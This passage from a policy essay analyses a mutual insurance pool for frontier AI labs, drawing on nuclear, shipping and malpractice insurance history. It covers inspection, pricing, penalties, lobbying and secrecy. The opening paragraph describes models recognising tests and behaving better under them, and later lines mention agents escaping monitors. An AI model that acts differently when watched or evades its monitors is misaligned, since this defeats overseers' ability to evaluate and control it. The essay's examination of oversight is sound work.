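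Inspectors could make the tests more realistic, but better models will probably get better at spotting them. They should therefore also study logs of real work, where a model is less likely to treat the task as a test. They could examine the model's internal workings too. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), Anthropic reported suppressing internal patterns associated with recognising a test, after which the model sometimes behaved worse. Inspectors could repeat such experiments only if the lab gave them access to those workings, which is much more sensitive than letting them send the model questions. None of these methods can rule out well-hidden bad behaviour, so a good test result should count for less than a bad one.

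### Setting terms without loss data

A pool won't have enough accidents to calculate prices from claims. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers use scores from performance tests as a partial substitute for loss data. Nuclear insurers have dealt with a similar shortage by modelling the steps that could lead to an accident and estimating how likely each one is. For an AI developer, the steps might be that someone steals a model, removes its safeguards and uses it to attack a power grid. Inspectors can estimate the likelihood of some steps better than that of the whole sequence, for example by testing how hard the model is to steal. The final estimate will still be very uncertain.

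The pool can avoid some of that uncertainty by making cover conditional on specified practices. In the earlier example, members only need to know that the cut in risk is worth more than the $200 million a year that the precaution and the inspection cost together, not whether the yearly chance of an accident is 0.5 percent or 2 percent. The 0.2-point cut is worth more than that, but a 0.1-point cut would be worth only $120 million, so the condition would waste money.

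That still requires evidence that the practice works, which might come from near misses, planted attacks and experiments on models. Trout also notes critics' complaint that insurers sometimes encourage box-ticking. Fixed conditions make this more likely, since a lab could install the required monitor and then ignore its alerts. Inspectors would have to check how the lab responds to alerts as well as whether the monitor is running.

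Membership conditions can also give every lab the same weakness. If the pool required all four labs to use one monitoring method, they would share any blind spot in that method. The pool should usually specify how many planted attacks a monitor must catch and let each lab decide how to catch them.

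## Penalising a member that falls short

Existing clubs use mild penalties constantly and harsh ones very rarely. A member that ignores the club's inspectors gets advice first, then a bad grade that its peers hear about, then a higher premium or deductible. After that, the club can suspend the member's cover, refuse to renew it and finally expel the member. Few cases get that far, either because the threat works or because the club is reluctant to carry it out, and outsiders usually can't tell which.

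### INPO's threats and NEIL's cover

INPO, the nuclear operators' inspection institute, relies mostly on advice and on the embarrassment of having a low grade read out to the other chief executives. It also visits plants with low grades more often. In an account of its methods published by the NRC, the federal nuclear regulator, INPO describes what happens if a member doesn't respond. INPO's chief executive takes the matter to the member's chief executive, then to its board, and can finally suspend its membership. Suspension had never been necessary by September 2007, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007).

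Suspension from INPO would hurt an operator because NEIL, the operators' mutual insurer, requires INPO membership, ties its premiums to INPO's grades, and checks INPO's reports for anything that could make a plant uninsurable. NEIL writes essentially all property insurance for American nuclear utilities, according to the rating agency AM Best (Captive International, *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed*, 2024). An operator that lost its NEIL cover would therefore have almost nowhere else to buy it, and federal rules require operators to carry property insurance if they can get it on reasonable terms.

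### What closed Peach Bottom

INPO's best-documented attempt to discipline a member concerns Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant with two working reactors. The fullest record is Austin (1988), a letter to the regulator from the president of Philadelphia Electric, the plant's operator, with INPO's chronology attached.

INPO's inspectors found clear evidence of decline in December 1984 and told the company's two top executives. They came back early, in December 1985, and gave the plant a 5, the worst grade. INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the chief executive, James Everett, that standards were "unacceptably low". Management was so defensive at the next meeting that INPO sent another letter about its attitude. In April 1986 Pate met the executives privately in Philadelphia. An evaluation that October found some improvement, and INPO raised the grade to 4.

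The NRC was acting separately. Gallo's *Enforcement History* lists the NRC's more serious actions against the plant from April 1981 onwards. In June 1986 the NRC fined the company $200,000 after a string of mistakes by licensed operators, and the NRC's senior staff official wrote to Everett. The NRC's chairman met Everett in November. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because of reports that operators were sleeping on shift.

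Those reports came from six General Electric engineers whom the utility had hired to make the operators more professional. They first told the utility's managers, then went to the NRC when nothing changed. Witnesses later described video games and rubber-band fights in the control room, and one occasion when everybody there was asleep. INPO had raised the plant's grade less than five months before the shutdown. Its inspectors had identified weak supervision but hadn't discovered how bad things were at night.

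INPO pressed much harder after the shutdown. At Everett's request, it set up a panel of five advisers from the industry. In August 1987 Pate told a board committee that the company's approach to running reactors had not changed, and in September INPO gave the plant another rating of 5. The company refused to show INPO its interviews about the sleeping operators and relented only after Pate insisted.

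On 11 January 1988 Pate sent the board committee a twelve-page letter. Pate wrote that the company had removed operators and the plant manager from their jobs but had apparently held nobody at headquarters accountable, and that moving the same managers into new positions would not help. Pate asked the company to pass the letter to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the NRC, but did not use the letter to threaten to suspend the company's membership.

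Austin forwarded the letter on 29 January, adding that senior management accepted full responsibility, and resigned five days later, according to the campaign group TMIA. The NRC's *Meeting Summary* (1988) records that by 21 April the company had a new chief executive, who told the regulator that the shutdown order had been necessary. The NRC, not INPO, decided when the plant could reopen. Its chairman, Zech, wrote later that year that the commission would not authorise a restart until it was satisfied about public safety. The first reactor restarted in 1989.

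INPO's letter probably helped remove the company's leaders, but it came three years after the first warning and more than nine months after the regulator had closed the plant. TMIA puts the company's loss from the shutdown at $58 million by January 1988. Pennsylvania's governor was also demanding public hearings. In more than two years of grades, visits and private letters, INPO alone had been unable to change the company's management.

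An AI pool should have the right to address a member's board, as INPO does. That right is less useful where a founder controls the votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta, because the board can't easily dismiss the person responsible. The pool would also need a way for employees and contractors to report problems directly to its inspectors.

### Ships that lose their class

A shipowner can lose cover without a vote by the other members. If a classification society withdraws a ship's class certificate because the owner hasn't made repairs, the club generally won't pay for accidents that happen before the certificate is restored. Insurance on the ship itself often ends automatically too, though cover for a ship at sea usually lasts until the next port. A club can also act on its own survey, for example by refusing to cover cargo damage until the owner fixes leaking hatch covers. Clubs rarely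 publish how often they restrict cover this way or how many owners they refuse to renew.

Losing cover can stop a ship from trading because others insist that it be insured. Under the treaty on pollution from ships' fuel, a ship of more than 1,000 gross tons needs a government certificate that it is insured, which the government issues based on a document from the club. Countries that have joined the treaty must check that ships using their ports are insured. Banks normally require club cover as a condition of lending for a ship, and companies that hire ships want it too.

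Withdrawing insurance penalises a member only as long as others insist on that insurance. In 2012 European sanctions stopped the shipowners' mutual insurance clubs from covering tankers that carried Iranian oil. Japan wanted the oil, so its government itself guaranteed up to $7.6 billion of liability. Since 2022 hundreds of tankers have carried Russian oil with little-known insurers or false insurance papers.

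The fuel treaty also protects victims when an owner loses cover. An insurer must generally give the government three months' notice before ending the cover behind a certificate, and it must still pay people harmed by a spill during that time. A club that pays for an owner who broke its rules can try to get the money back from the owner. An AI pool should work the same way. If it stopped paying when a lab broke the rules, victims would lose compensation in the cases where the lab had been most careless.

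### Surcharges on doctors

Doctors' mutuals prefer to penalise a member by charging more. Rolph (1991), in *Merit Rating for Physicians' Malpractice Premiums*, reports a 1986 survey in which 28 of 31 doctor-owned insurers put surcharges on doctors with bad claims records. In most programmes, surcharges affected fewer than 1 percent of the insured doctors and at most doubled their premiums. Few insurers based the amount on the doctor's likely future claims, and most chose a sum that seemed suitable as a mild punishment.

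The insurers also had ways to change how a doctor practised. In the same survey, 87 percent restricted some doctors, for example by limiting the procedures they could perform, while 42 percent used further training and 36 percent used supervision. Again, these measures applied to fewer than 1 percent of policyholders. Only four insurers used deductibles, partly because a doctor who must pay part of a settlement may want to fight a claim that the insurer would rather settle.

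Rolph describes cancelling a policy as the ultimate measure but doesn't report how often it happens. A doctor whose mutual refuses to renew can often buy cover from a specialist insurer at a much higher price. The doctor usually has to buy it, because many hospitals won't let an uninsured doctor treat patients.

Surcharges for a bad record are small compared with the differences in premiums between medical specialties. At one New Jersey insurer in 1988, yearly premiums ranged from $4,000 for an allergist to $42,000 for a neurosurgeon. An allergist whose premium was doubled would still have paid less than a fifth of what a neurosurgeon with a perfect record paid.

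### Mild penalties in a pool of four labs

A bad grade embarrasses nuclear executives partly because some twenty of their peers hear it, few of whom compete for the same customers. In a pool of three to six AI developers, those peers would be rivals who could use a bad grade to win business. Fear of a leaked grade might change labs' behaviour, but it would also give them more reason to hide problems from the inspectors who set the grades.

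A surcharge could work well for routine precautions. In the earlier example, four labs, each with $50 billion, split the cost of a $120 billion accident equally, and a precaution that costs a lab $120 million a year saves it only $60 million. If everyone takes the precaution, each lab's annual premium is about $440 million, with $360 million for expected losses and $80 million for inspections. A lab that quietly skips the precaution gains $60 million, so a 14 percent surcharge on its premium cancels the gain. If inspectors catch only half of the labs that skip it, the surcharge has to be 27 percent.

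Raising the retention stops helping at about $26.7 billion, because the total share of the lab at fault is then $50 billion, which is all it can pay. At that point the precaution is worth $100 million to the lab, still less than it costs, so the pool would have to add a surcharge of at least $20 million.

### What would stop an early release

Releasing a model early can bring in far more money than skipping a precaution saves. Suppose a lab has promised the pool three more months of testing and releases its new model immediately instead. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, as Fortune reported from a securities filing in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The other assumptions are illustrative:

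- The new model raises revenue by 20 percent, or $3.4 billion over the three months.
- Half of that pays for the computing needed to serve customers, so the lab gains $1.7 billion.
- After the three months, revenue is the same as if the lab had waited.
- The lab's normal premium is the $440 million from the example.
- The calculation ignores tax, interest and the lab's own small share of the added risk.

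The surcharge then has to exceed $1.7 billion, nearly four years' premiums, if the pool is certain to impose it. The lab could not hide the release, but it could claim to have finished the tests, and the board might back down. The table therefore also shows the surcharge needed if the lab expects only a 50% chance of being penalised.

| Rise in revenue from the new model | Gain from releasing it early | Surcharge if certain | Surcharge if the chance is half |
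|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | $425 million | $425 million (1 year's premium) | $850 million (2 years') |
| 20 percent | $1.7 billion | $1.7 billion (4 years') | $3.4 billion (8 years') |
| 50 percent | $4.25 billion | $4.25 billion (10 years') | $8.5 billion (19 years') |

Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47 percent over the previous quarter, so the last row is roughly right if all such growth depends on the new model. Even that row is too low if an early release also wins customers who never leave. Doctors usually face at most a doubling of their premium, and a doubling here would cancel only the gain in the first row.

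A pool shouldn't automatically charge enough to stop every early release. If three months of tests would cut the yearly chance of a $120 billion accident by 0.2 percentage points, they prevent at most $240 million of damage on average. A surcharge equal to that damage would let a lab that gains $1.7 billion from releasing early pay and go ahead. The tests would have to cut the chance by 1.4 points to prevent as much damage as the lab gains, although the lab's gain overstates the benefit to society because some of it comes from rivals' customers. For a $2 trillion accident, the same 0.2-point cut is worth $4 billion, and the lab should wait. A pool therefore has to estimate the danger before it can set a sensible surcharge, and the estimate will be contentious.

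Collecting the money would also be difficult. A lab that owed $1.7 billion might leave the pool and dispute the bill, so members should deposit the money in advance with a bank that releases it when independent adjudicators tell it to. Courts in common-law countries may also refuse to enforce a contractual penalty far above the harm it compensates for, which is another reason to tie the amount to the added risk. The surcharge should not reduce the other members' premiums, because they would then profit from finding a rival guilty. It could go into a reserve for victims instead.

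### Expelling a lab from a very small pool

A shipowners' club that drops one owner loses a small part of its premiums, but an AI pool that dropped one lab would lose a large part of its money. In the table, each lab is again assumed to have $50 billion.

| Members before the expulsion | The pool's money | Each remaining member's share of a $120 billion accident |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Falls from $150 billion to $100 billion | Rises from $40 billion to $60 billion, more than it has |
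| 4 | Falls from $200 billion to $150 billion | Rises from $30 billion to $40 billion |
| 6 | Falls from $300 billion to $250 billion | Rises from $20 billion to $24 billion |

A pool of three could no longer pay for the accident, so its members would hesitate to expel anyone, and the lab that fell short would know this.

In a pool of four, expulsion might save the offender money. In the example, a lab outside the pool that takes no precautions spends $310 million a year less on average than a member that follows the rules, because bankruptcy limits its losses. The expelled lab loses protection against a ruinous accident, though a company as rich as Alphabet would hardly need it, and no longer has to admit inspectors.

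When all members pay the same premium, they have the strongest financial reason to expel the most dangerous lab, which is also the one the public most needs someone to inspect. Suppose three careful labs each have a 0.3 percent yearly chance of an accident and a fourth has a 1 percent chance. Expelling the fourth saves each of the others about $210 million a year, even though fewer members are left to share the cost of their own accidents. Expelling a lab as careful as they are would save them nothing. If the expelled lab later caused an accident, its victims would receive $50 billion instead of $120 billion.

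Members' votes on penalties would be suspect because, in a pool of three, two labs would be voting on a rival whose customers they might gain. A panel of people who neither work for a member nor own shares in one should therefore decide on suspensions and expulsions. This would also make it harder for members to use penalties to shut out a competitor.

Suspending cover for a single model would usually be better than expelling the lab. Shipowners' clubs insure each ship separately, so they can stop covering a neglected tanker and still cover the rest of the owner's fleet. A pool could do the same with a model whose agents had escaped their monitors. If the suspended model then caused the $120 billion accident, the pool would still pay the victims but would first take everything the lab had. Like the earlier rule that the lab at fault pays first, this would give the lab more reason to be careful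 while leaving the other three labs a reason to keep inspecting.

### Who would insist on cover

Suspension from the pool would be much more serious if the law barred developers from operating without insurance. Nuclear operators have to carry private insurance for harm to the public, according to the NRC's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Without a law like that for AI developers, a pool would depend on the people a lab does business with to make suspension matter.

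A few large customers, such as banks or government departments, could provide 1 percent of a lab's revenue, and losing that much could outweigh what the lab saves by leaving the pool. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate, a year's revenue is $68 billion. If half of any lost revenue would have been profit, losing 1 percent costs $340 million a year, slightly more than the $310 million that the lab in the example saves by leaving. But these customers would first have to care about harm to strangers, which is what the pool covers. Customers mostly want a supplier to pay for the customers' own losses. They would care more about harm to strangers if those strangers could sue them as well as the lab.

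Lenders have a better reason to insist on cover, because a $120 billion judgment could leave a lab unable to repay them. They could treat loss of cover as a default on the loan, much as a bank does with a mortgaged ship. This would put little pressure on a lab that raised its money from shareholders instead.

Cloud providers could impose the harshest penalty, since a lab can't serve its models without computers, but they are also the least likely to act. Google is both a cloud provider and a frontier developer, so it would have to cut off a competitor or leave the rule unenforced. Anthropic's suppliers would not want to give up its roughly $800 billion of computing commitments over a failed inspection. A government that depended on a suspended lab's models might also provide the cover itself, as Japan did for its tankers.

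## Keeping the pool from protecting its members against outside scrutiny

A mutual pays less when its members have fewer accidents, but also when victims can't sue, can't prove their case or can't collect much if they win. Suppose again that each of four labs has a 0.5 percent yearly chance of causing a $120 billion accident, so the pool expects to pay $2.4 billion a year. If every lab takes the $120 million precaution, the expected bill falls by $960 million, but the precautions cost $480 million and the inspections $320 million, leaving a net saving of $160 million. A law that capped damages at $60 billion per accident would save the pool $1.2 billion a year, and the pool would only have to pay for lobbying.

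Existing clubs have saved money both ways. Their efforts to limit claims usually came with a respectable defence, and an AI pool's would too.

### Shipowners and the American pollution guarantee

Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil in Alaska. Most ships that visit the United States now need a certificate showing that a guarantor will pay for a spill, up to a legal limit. Victims can sue the guarantor directly, and the guarantor generally can't use the owner's breach of an insurance policy as a reason not to pay.

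The shipowners' clubs were the obvious guarantors because they had given the government similar guarantees under earlier laws and had a near monopoly on cheap pollution cover. But the clubs in the International Group refused to act as guarantors. They argued that an American court might make a guarantor pay without limit, because owners lose their own limit after gross negligence and individual states can impose unlimited liability.

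The US Coast Guard, which ran the scheme, rejected this argument in *Financial Responsibility for Water Pollution (Vessels)* (1994). It agreed that no insurer could survive unlimited liability but found nothing in the act that would expose guarantors to it. The clubs already accepted direct claims without policy defences under a 1969 treaty, although its liability limits were lower and victims could hardly ever break them. The Coast Guard thought the industry was really objecting to the act itself, which shipowners had opposed before it passed. The shipowners on the clubs' boards would not let the managers soften their position.

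Oil kept moving after the rule reached tankers on 28 December 1994, though many in the industry had feared it would stop. New companies had begun to sell the guarantee, and West of England's *OPA 90* (1994), a notice to its members, describes several of them. Shoreline was a mutual whose members had to cover any shortfall. FirstLine paid the victims and then demanded the whole sum back from the owner. Owners also kept their club cover, and the clubs wrote letters to help them get certificates.

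Tankers kept coming to US ports. The Coast Guard had forecast that the certificates might cost as much as $450 million a year, but its witness at a June 1996 hearing put the figure at about $70 million (transcript in House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, *The Federal Requirements for Vessels to Obtain Evidence of Financial Responsibility*, 1997). Shipping's representatives called even that a waste, because the clubs still paid for spills and the guarantee mattered only if a club refused. Chris Horrocks of the International Chamber of Shipping knew of only one case in 18 months in which a guarantor might have to pay.

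Later that year the managers of three clubs helped to create another guarantor, SIGCo, which replaced FirstLine. It had $25 million of capital, according to Gard's *US Pollution Certificates of Financial Responsibility (COFRs)* (1996), and by January 1998 it led the market (UK P&I Club, *Circular 4/98*, 1998). The clubs took no shares in SIGCo, and they still refused to be guarantors themselves (UK P&I Club, *US Oil Pollution Certification under OPA 90*).

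The clubs had an excellent record of paying for spills, as the Coast Guard's witness acknowledged, so their refusal to provide the guarantee doesn't seem to have left victims unpaid. It did put pressure on Congress, and at the hearing Horrocks asked for the removal of the rule that lets victims claim directly from the guarantor. The pressure failed because outsiders were willing to sell the guarantee. The clubs' own members paid most of the cost, and small firms suffered most. OMI Petrolink, which had about $50 million in business and unloaded large tankers in the Gulf of Mexico, spent more than $1 million on certificates in 1995, while its main competitor was big enough to insure itself.

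An AI pool would have the same motive and a stronger bargaining position. If Congress required each lab to carry $2 billion of catastrophe cover and only the pool could supply it, the pool could refuse to issue policies until Congress capped damages. Trout expects commercial insurers to stop at around $500 million, so none could step in as Shoreline did. The government would then have to choose between closing the labs and giving in. Trout's fallback, a compulsory pool of commercial insurers, would remove this threat only if regulators had set up its contracts and funding beforehand.

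### Doctors' insurers and limits on damages

In 1975 California limited the compensation for a malpractice victim's pain and suffering to $250,000, with no adjustment for inflation. Doctors' insurers have defended the limit ever since. When a 2014 ballot measure proposed raising it to about $1.1 million, The Doctors Company, Norcal Mutual and other insurers spent tens of millions of dollars opposing the measure, and voters rejected it by about two to one. The legislature raised the limit in 2022 in a compromise that both sides accepted.

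The insurers say that limits on damages keep premiums low enough for doctors to stay in practice, and that victims can still recover their medical bills and lost earnings in full. The concern about premiums is reasonable for companies that doctors founded because they couldn't buy cover. But limits may also make care worse. *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) compared hospitals in five states that introduced limits between 2003 and 2005 with hospitals elsewhere, and found that patient safety generally declined after the change. This is only one study of one period, but the result is what we would expect if fear of lawsuits makes hospitals more careful.

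It isn't clear how much insurers' lobbying achieves. Trout cites a study of the major American liability reforms of the 1970s and 1980s that found surprisingly little evidence that the insurance lobby had much influence. Trout adds that victims' lawyers push the other way, and that courts tend to award more when they know a defendant is insured.

These replies are weaker for AI. Thousands of lawyers who make a living from malpractice cases will fight to keep them, but no comparable group yet makes a living from AI catastrophes. The largest developers can already lobby effectively on their own, but a pool would give the whole industry a single position, supported by estimates of likely losses that legislators couldn't check. When a pool tells Congress that unlimited liability would make AI uninsurable, Congress will need someone outside the pool who has seen the figures and can assess the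 claim.

### Reports that the public can't read

In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, part of the campaign group Public Citizen, asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for INPO's reports on incidents at nuclear plants. INPO had given the commission copies on condition that it didn't release them. The commission refused, and the case went on for eight years.

The full D.C. Circuit sided with INPO, seven to four, in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992). The Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold confidential commercial information. The court ruled that information a company gives the government voluntarily is confidential if the company wouldn't normally publish it. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision in March 1993, according to the Department of Justice.

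INPO defended keeping its reports confidential by arguing that they depend on frank comments from plant employees, who would presumably say less if a newspaper or a victim's lawyer might read them. Other plants and the regulator would then learn less from each accident. The regulator could have compelled the plants' operators to hand over the reports, but the trial judge accepted INPO's argument because documents produced under compulsion were likely to be less candid and to arrive later.

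The argument is plausible, but it was never really tested in the case. In 1991 a panel of the appeals court asked for testimony from ordinary plant workers on whether secrecy affected what they told INPO. The full court threw out that decision and adopted its general rule, which made the workers' testimony irrelevant.

In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court made it easier for agencies to withhold information that companies must give them. Lower courts had required an agency to show that publication would do the company substantial competitive harm. Agencies no longer have to show this, at least if the company keeps the information private and the government has promised to do the same. A law that only required an AI pool to send its inspection reports to a regulator would therefore probably not make them public.

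Medical peer review has similar protection. In *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), a federal judge in Washington refused to let a dead patient's family see the minutes of meetings at which the staff had discussed the case. The judge reasoned that doctors would not criticise one another honestly if a court might later read what they said. Nearly every state now has a law protecting peer review, and in 2005 Congress protected the analyses that hospitals share with approved patient-safety organisations. These laws generally don't cover the patient's own medical records, so a family can still find out what happened, but it can't use what the doctors said about it afterwards.

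The GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors, gives some idea of what the public loses when an industry body warns its members privately. The NRC was issuing about 90 public notices a year to warn plants of possible safety problems. In about 12 cases over two years, it dropped a notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. One dropped notice concerned relief valves with the wrong settings at three plants, which could have disabled a safety system. The public could read each plant's report of its own problem, but not INPO's warning to every operator that other plants might have the same fault.

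That was roughly 6 percent of the notices the regulator would otherwise have issued. The loss was modest because operators also had to report incidents directly to the regulator, which published the reports. AI developers face much weaker reporting duties, so a pool that collected near-miss reports from every lab and kept them secret could easily hold the only complete record of how frontier models fail.

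Labs have good reasons to want that record closed, since it would describe security flaws that attackers could use and methods that rivals could copy. But it would also contain the evidence that a victim's lawyer most wants, and a board made up of labs would find it hard to separate the good reasons for secrecy from the wish to avoid liability.

### The doctor who worked with midwives

Around 1980, two nurse-midwives opened an independent practice in Nashville, with an obstetrician, Darrell Martin, to supervise them and take over in emergencies. Martin bought malpractice insurance from State Volunteer Mutual, Tennessee's leading malpractice insurer, but the doctor-owned company cancelled his policy. The midwives couldn't safely work without an insured doctor, so the cancellation threatened their practice.

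The insurer treated this as an ordinary decision about risk. A doctor responsible for births attended by someone else may well face more claims, and any insurer can decline to cover that risk. But the midwives competed for patients with obstetricians whom the company insured, and one of those obstetricians, Hibbett, sat on its board. The Federal Trade Commission brought a case against the insurer, which ended in a 1983 consent order prohibiting the company from unreasonably discriminating against doctors who work with independent midwives.

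The midwives also sued. Much of their case, *Nurse Midwifery Associates v. Hibbett*, which a federal appeal court decided in 1990, concerned whether the defendants were separate enough to conspire with one another. American competition law punishes agreements between separate parties, and courts usually treat a company and its directors as one party, so the midwives had to argue that some of the doctors were acting as competitors. An AI developer might face the same obstacle if it sued a pool whose board, made up of its rivals, had rejected it.

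An AI pool could also put pressure on outsiders through its members, as the Tennessee insurer did. Google, for example, hosts other companies' models on its cloud service. Suppose the pool doubled the premium of any member that hosted models from developers outside the pool. This could be a sensible precaution, because nobody has inspected those models, but it could also keep a cheaper competitor away from customers. One test is whether the pool adds the same surcharge for hosting a member's model with similar abilities and safeguards. If not, the pool should have to produce inspection results that explain the difference.

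Refusing a company membership does the most damage when the law requires insurance. That requirement would also make the pool's other penalties effective, as the last section explained, so a pool with more power to discipline its members can also do more harm to a company it keeps out.

### Keeping the industry's standards low

Under a negligence rule, as Trout warned, a monopoly insurer may resist higher standards that would make some of its members look careless.

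Insurance pools don't always protect their members from outside scrutiny, as the history of anaesthesia shows. In the 1980s an insurer owned by Harvard's teaching hospitals found that anaesthetists accounted for a much larger share of its payouts than of the doctors it covered. Anaesthetists at those hospitals agreed on minimum standards for monitoring patients during surgery, and in 1986 their national society adopted similar ones. Malpractice law was based on negligence, so the standards gave patients' lawyers a new way to prove carelessness. The hospitals went ahead anyway, since they were already paying for a lot of injuries and the monitoring was cheap.

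The four labs' figures show when a pool would make the same choice. The precaution and the inspections cost $800 million a year in total. If courts would clear any lab that had taken the precaution, requiring it would save the pool up to $2.4 billion a year in damages. The requirement would then be worthwhile if the pool expected to lose more than a third of its cases without the precaution. If the precaution made no difference in court, the pool would benefit only from having fewer accidents, and the requirement would be worthwhile only if the pool expected to lose more than five-sixths of its cases.

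Anaesthetists had lost many lawsuits and knew roughly what the next one would cost, but AI developers have no court judgments over a catastrophe to learn from. Their lawyers could reasonably guess that judges would defer to the industry, in which case a pool would save money by leaving its standards unchanged. Strict liability or a minimum standard set by a regulator would remove this incentive.

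### Self-policing in Japan before Fukushima

Tepco, the company that ran the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, admitted in 2002 that it had falsified inspection records for years. An inspector who had worked for a contractor had reported the falsification to the government two years earlier, and officials had given his name to Tepco. In 2005 Japan's nuclear industry set up its own technical institute, whose work included peer reviews of plants.

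In 2008 Tepco's engineers calculated that a tsunami at the plant could reach 15.7 metres, but its defences were designed for about 6 metres. Managers asked for more research. Tepco gave the estimate to the regulator on 7 March 2011, four days before a tsunami of almost that height flooded the plant and led to three meltdowns.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Juraku and Sugawara that describes Japan's nuclear governance in this period as "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge beneath formal compliance with procedures. In 2012 Tepco's own reform committee said that one motive was the company's fear that adding protection against severe accidents would alarm people living nearby and help its opponents in court. Tepco's former executives maintained that the 2008 figure was too speculative to act on, and Japanese courts acquitted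 them of criminal negligence, finding that they could not have foreseen such a tsunami.

Japanese law already made operators strictly liable for nuclear accidents, with no upper limit, but that was not enough to prevent the Fukushima accident. The other operators, however, owed nothing for Tepco's accidents until 2011, when the government created a fund to which they all contribute. The peer reviewers' employers therefore had no direct financial reason to press Tepco about its sea wall. Supporters of an AI pool can fairly say that it would give developers a direct financial reason to press each other about safety.

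Sharing losses might not have been enough, though, because a warning about tsunamis at one plant would have led people to question the safety of other plants on the coast. AI developers have a similar problem. Suppose somebody suspects that a flaw in the way all four labs train their models adds 0.2 percentage points to each lab's yearly chance of a $2 trillion accident. Fixing it would delay every lab's next model, at a cost of $500 million each. The fix is worth $16 billion a year to society, but only $1.6 billion to the pool, whose members would go bankrupt after paying a tenth of the damage. Since the delay would cost them $2 billion in total, they would be better off if nobody investigated the flaw.

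The heads of AI companies talk about catastrophe far more openly than Tepco's managers did. OpenAI has disclosed its agents' misbehaviour, and Anthropic has let METR read internal evidence. But general warnings do a company little harm, and each lab still decides which specific findings to release. The labs most likely to repeat Tepco's conduct are probably those about to make a major release or sell shares, because that is when a newly discovered danger would cost them the most money.

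### Whether private oversight displaces public oversight

Governments may also stop building their own expertise if a pool seems to be doing the job, which Trout calls a very warranted concern. The history of nuclear regulation provides some evidence for it. In 1982 the regulator cut back its special inspections of plant management because INPO was doing something similar, though in 1991 the GAO found no sign that the regulator was still substituting INPO's evaluations for its own inspections. The regulator's inspectors at each plant had to read INPO's reports and check that the operator had disclosed any significant safety problem the reports described, but could not keep copies or base enforcement on them.

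Public Citizen, which opposed nuclear power, compared 56 INPO documents with the regulator's assessments of the same plants. It concluded that the regulator had failed to address issues INPO had raised in all eight areas it evaluated, according to Energy Daily's *Public citizen slams NRC on nuclear inspections*. INPO aims above the legal minimum, so a weakness it criticises may not break any rule. Still, an outsider could make the comparison only by obtaining reports that the public wasn't supposed to see.

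Trout replies that private and public oversight can strengthen each other, since an industry polices itself more seriously when the government threatens to intervene. The Peach Bottom case supports this, since the plant's operator replaced its leaders only after the regulator had closed the plant. Insurers also sometimes develop a safety measure and then lobby for a law requiring it, as they did with airbags.

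When INPO began, a regulator could already shut down reactors. An AI pool might start before any comparable regulator exists, and its members could then point to the pool as a reason not to create one. That would remove the threat that Trout's reply depends on.

The proposals now before American lawmakers rely heavily on private verifiers. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House in July, would make the largest developers hire licensed verifiers that report to federal overseers (Weil 2026). Connecticut has passed a law creating a pilot scheme with up to five such organisations. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, as banks chose the agencies that rated their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. Weil would rather use insurers, who lose money if they misjudge a developer.

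A mutual falls between these models because its members would lose money after a bad inspection but would also own the inspectors. Weil accepts that an ordinary insurer has little more at stake than a paid auditor in a catastrophe too big for it to cover, and would keep public oversight for those risks. The same reasoning applies to the pool for any accident that would bankrupt all its members.

Weil also argues that a government able to check private verifiers properly would have less need for them. This is partly right, but reviewing an inspection takes fewer people than carrying one out. A regulator with a few dozen capable engineers could read every report on four labs and repeat the tests that looked doubtful, but it probably couldn't inspect the labs itself each time one of them changed a model.

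### Safeguards and what they cost

Most of the board should be independent directors, who neither work for a member nor own shares in one. Seven well-paid directors might cost $5 million a year, which is very little next to $320 million for inspections. The larger drawback is that the labs would cooperate less, since the law firms in an earlier section accepted intrusive audits partly because they owned the insurer. Independent directors also know only what the staff tell them, so the chief inspector should report to them directly. The charter could require the pool to get their approval before lobbying on liability and to publish the figures behind its position. Members could still lobby separately, but without the authority of an insurer.

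The law should let the regulator demand any inspection report, keep it and act on it. Nuclear inspectors have only limited access to INPO's evaluations, which is a poor model for AI, an industry with much less public oversight. Giving the regulator this access would make staff somewhat less candid with the pool's inspectors. If inspectors then caught only half of the labs that skip the precaution, instead of 80 percent, the surcharge needed to deter them would rise from $75 million to $120 million. Higher penalties can make up for some lost candour in routine matters. But they don't help when an engineer keeps quiet about a danger that nobody was looking for, so the law should also protect employees who speak to inspectors.

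Lawmakers could apply the distinction used for hospitals, keeping inspectors' opinions out of court but leaving the underlying facts available to victims. Labs would then try to describe awkward facts as opinions, and judges would have to decide which were which.

Labs should have to report serious incidents to a public body as well as to the pool, as nuclear operators do. California's 2025 law already requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury, but it exempts those reports from public-records requests. It would be better to publish a short factual account of each incident once other labs have had time to fix the same flaw, perhaps after 90 days. Reports will sometimes lead to lawsuits, and a badly written one could help an attacker.

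The pool could buy reinsurance for a small part of each lab's risk from outside reinsurers who see the inspection reports and set their own price for each lab. Insurers quoted Trout yearly premiums of 6 to 10 percent of the amount covered. At that rate, $100 million of cover would cost $6 million to $10 million per lab, or up to $40 million a year for four labs. If each lab had a 0.3 percent yearly chance of an accident, the pool would get back an average of only $300,000 per lab, so the main reason to buy the cover would be to get a second opinion on each lab's risk. If reinsurers charged one lab twice as much as another while the pool charged them the same, the pool's board would have to explain why. However, reinsurers who know too little about the labs may charge them all the same high price.

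Reinsurers also won't restrain the pool's lobbying. Lloyd's of London, the clubs' main reinsurer, took their side in the dispute over pollution guarantees because it too would have had to pay if courts had removed the limit on liability.

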